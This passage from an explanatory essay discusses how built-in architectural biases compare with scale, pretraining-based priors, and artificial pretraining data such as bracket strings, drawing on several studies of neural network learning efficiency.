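Wang then tried several substitutes for the built-in symmetry. With rotated copies covering every orientation, the ratio fell to between 1.06 and 1.46, which is good enough for many purposes. Wang also tried a soft preference for symmetry, and scaling up an unconstrained network while the data covered only part of the range. At best, these substitutes closed the gap in task performance, but none made the network exactly symmetric.

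The symmetric network's error was equal across orientations, but that doesn't make it low. In the familiar orientations, the unconstrained network did at least as well. In three dimensions, the symmetric network's squared error was 43% of the error from predicting that nothing changes. All the experiments ran on a laptop, so they can't rule out that a vastly larger network would learn the symmetry by itself. They do show that built-in symmetry gives the learner a way to make predictions where it has no data, a benefit that doesn't depend on either scaling prediction.

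### Vision transformers

For photographs, more data has made up for a weaker bias. The vision transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, has no local filters, so it must learn which parts of a picture belong together. It did worse than convolutional networks of similar size after training on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, but better after training on 300 million images.

Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) found a similar reversal with a different measure of success. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, they tested how well the internal activity of over 600 vision networks predicts recordings from the brains of monkeys and people looking at pictures. After little training, architecture made a large difference. CORnet-S, a convolutional network with feedback loops modelled on the brain, scored well almost at once, while vision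 transformers lagged. With more training, the gaps narrowed and some transformers overtook CORnet-S.

The narrowing alone can't show which scaling prediction is right, because all the scores approach a ceiling. If one network is 0.4 below the ceiling and another is 0.2 below, and more training divides both shortfalls by ten, the gap between the networks shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, although one shortfall is still twice the other. The overtaking is more informative, since a constant factor can't produce it. Either the transformers improve faster or their ceiling is higher. That fits Sutton's account, and it makes sense for this bias, because the assumption that nearby pixels matter most is only approximately true of photographs. It is weak evidence about exact symmetries, such as the rotation of a molecule.

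### Can earlier training take the place of wiring?

A network's starting weights are part of its bias, so training it on something else first might give it a useful bias without changing the architecture. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried this with a prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". Their prior favours rules with few parts.

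In each round, the researchers drew a language from the prior, trained a copy of the network on some of the language's strings, and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn that language better. After 25,000 rounds, the starting weights suited the whole family of languages.

In tests on 56 formal languages, a network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as a symbolic program that searches for the rule directly. A specially prepared network with the same architecture needed nearly as few examples as the program. It learned each language in at most five minutes, while the program sometimes took a week.

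The advantage almost disappeared on ordinary English. After training on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to children, the prepared network had a perplexity of 19.66, compared with 19.75 for the ordinary one, a difference of less than a hundredth of a bit per word. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words among which the model is choosing.) McCoy and Griffiths point out that a bias can add little when there is so much text. The prepared network often did substantially better with less text, and it handled deeply nested phrases better, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". But the largest gains came in small networks trained on little text and in large networks trained on a lot of it.

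*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the method produces a good starting point rather than a prior. A prior counts against unlikely hypotheses throughout learning, whereas nothing holds a network near its starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the training sets of 10 or 100 strings. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 passes, the network began to memorise its examples and its predictions for new strings got worse.

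They also found that the original test was too easy, because it covered only the 25 most common strings of each language. On the language in which some number of As is followed by the same number of Bs, the network got a perfect score after 1,000 examples. But it correctly predicted where the string ended only for strings with up to 38 As, and 100 times as many examples raised that limit only to 45. The symbolic program had found the rule, which works for any number of As.

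Part of this dispute is only about the word "prior". The evidence that the bias wears off is more serious, because it undermines the comparison with the symbolic program. The tenfold saving over random starting weights may still hold, since Well and colleagues didn't test it.

### Brackets before English

In a simpler version of the same idea, researchers have trained larger language models briefly on artificial data before any real text. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one, but pairs of different types may cross, as in ([)]. English has similar long-distance links, such as the one between a subject and a verb several words later.

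A model with a billion weights reached a certain error after training on 1.63 billion tokens of web text. When first trained on about 30 million tokens of brackets, it reached the same error after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. By the paper's calculation, each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text. A short program can generate all the brackets, so the saving comes from a very small amount of information about form.

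Several controls suggest that the structure of the brackets matters. Training first on random strings made the model worse than no preparation at all. Imitations that matched only the frequencies of short runs of brackets helped less than the real brackets. After training on English, the attention units that had been important for brackets also mattered more than randomly chosen ones. In tests on a smaller model, however, error on English was lowest after only about 30 million tokens of these brackets and rose with further bracket training.

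Two studies report that starting with other kinds of artificial data makes training more efficient. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models of up to 1.3 billion weights first trained on the output of simple algorithms, which made up 0.1% to 0.3% of their data. They then matched the error of ordinary training with 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the usual code or 86% of the usual mathematics. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used data from grids of cells that change step by step according to a rule about their neighbours. Starting with 164 million tokens of this data improved language modelling by up to 6% and sped up training by up to 1.6 times. It also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of real text.

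Large savings in tokens can correspond to tiny improvements in the model. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) puts the reduction in final loss at about 0.6% in the billion-weight bracket experiment. Loss falls so slowly by the end of training that even this small gain would otherwise take hundreds of millions more tokens.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* also reports that models gradually lost what they had learned from artificial data once they moved on to real text, and that repeating the real text helped more than any of the artificial data tested. This fits what Well and colleagues found with formal languages. It also suggests that the benefit is a head start that matters less as training gets longer, so at large scale it would help even less than a constant-factor gain. A bias wired into the architecture doesn't fade this way. In Wang's symmetric networks, every possible setting of the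 weights satisfies the symmetry, so training can't remove it.

The bias may fade because all the artificial data comes at the start of training. Hu and colleagues suggested mixing brackets and text throughout training, which might prevent this, but they didn't test it.
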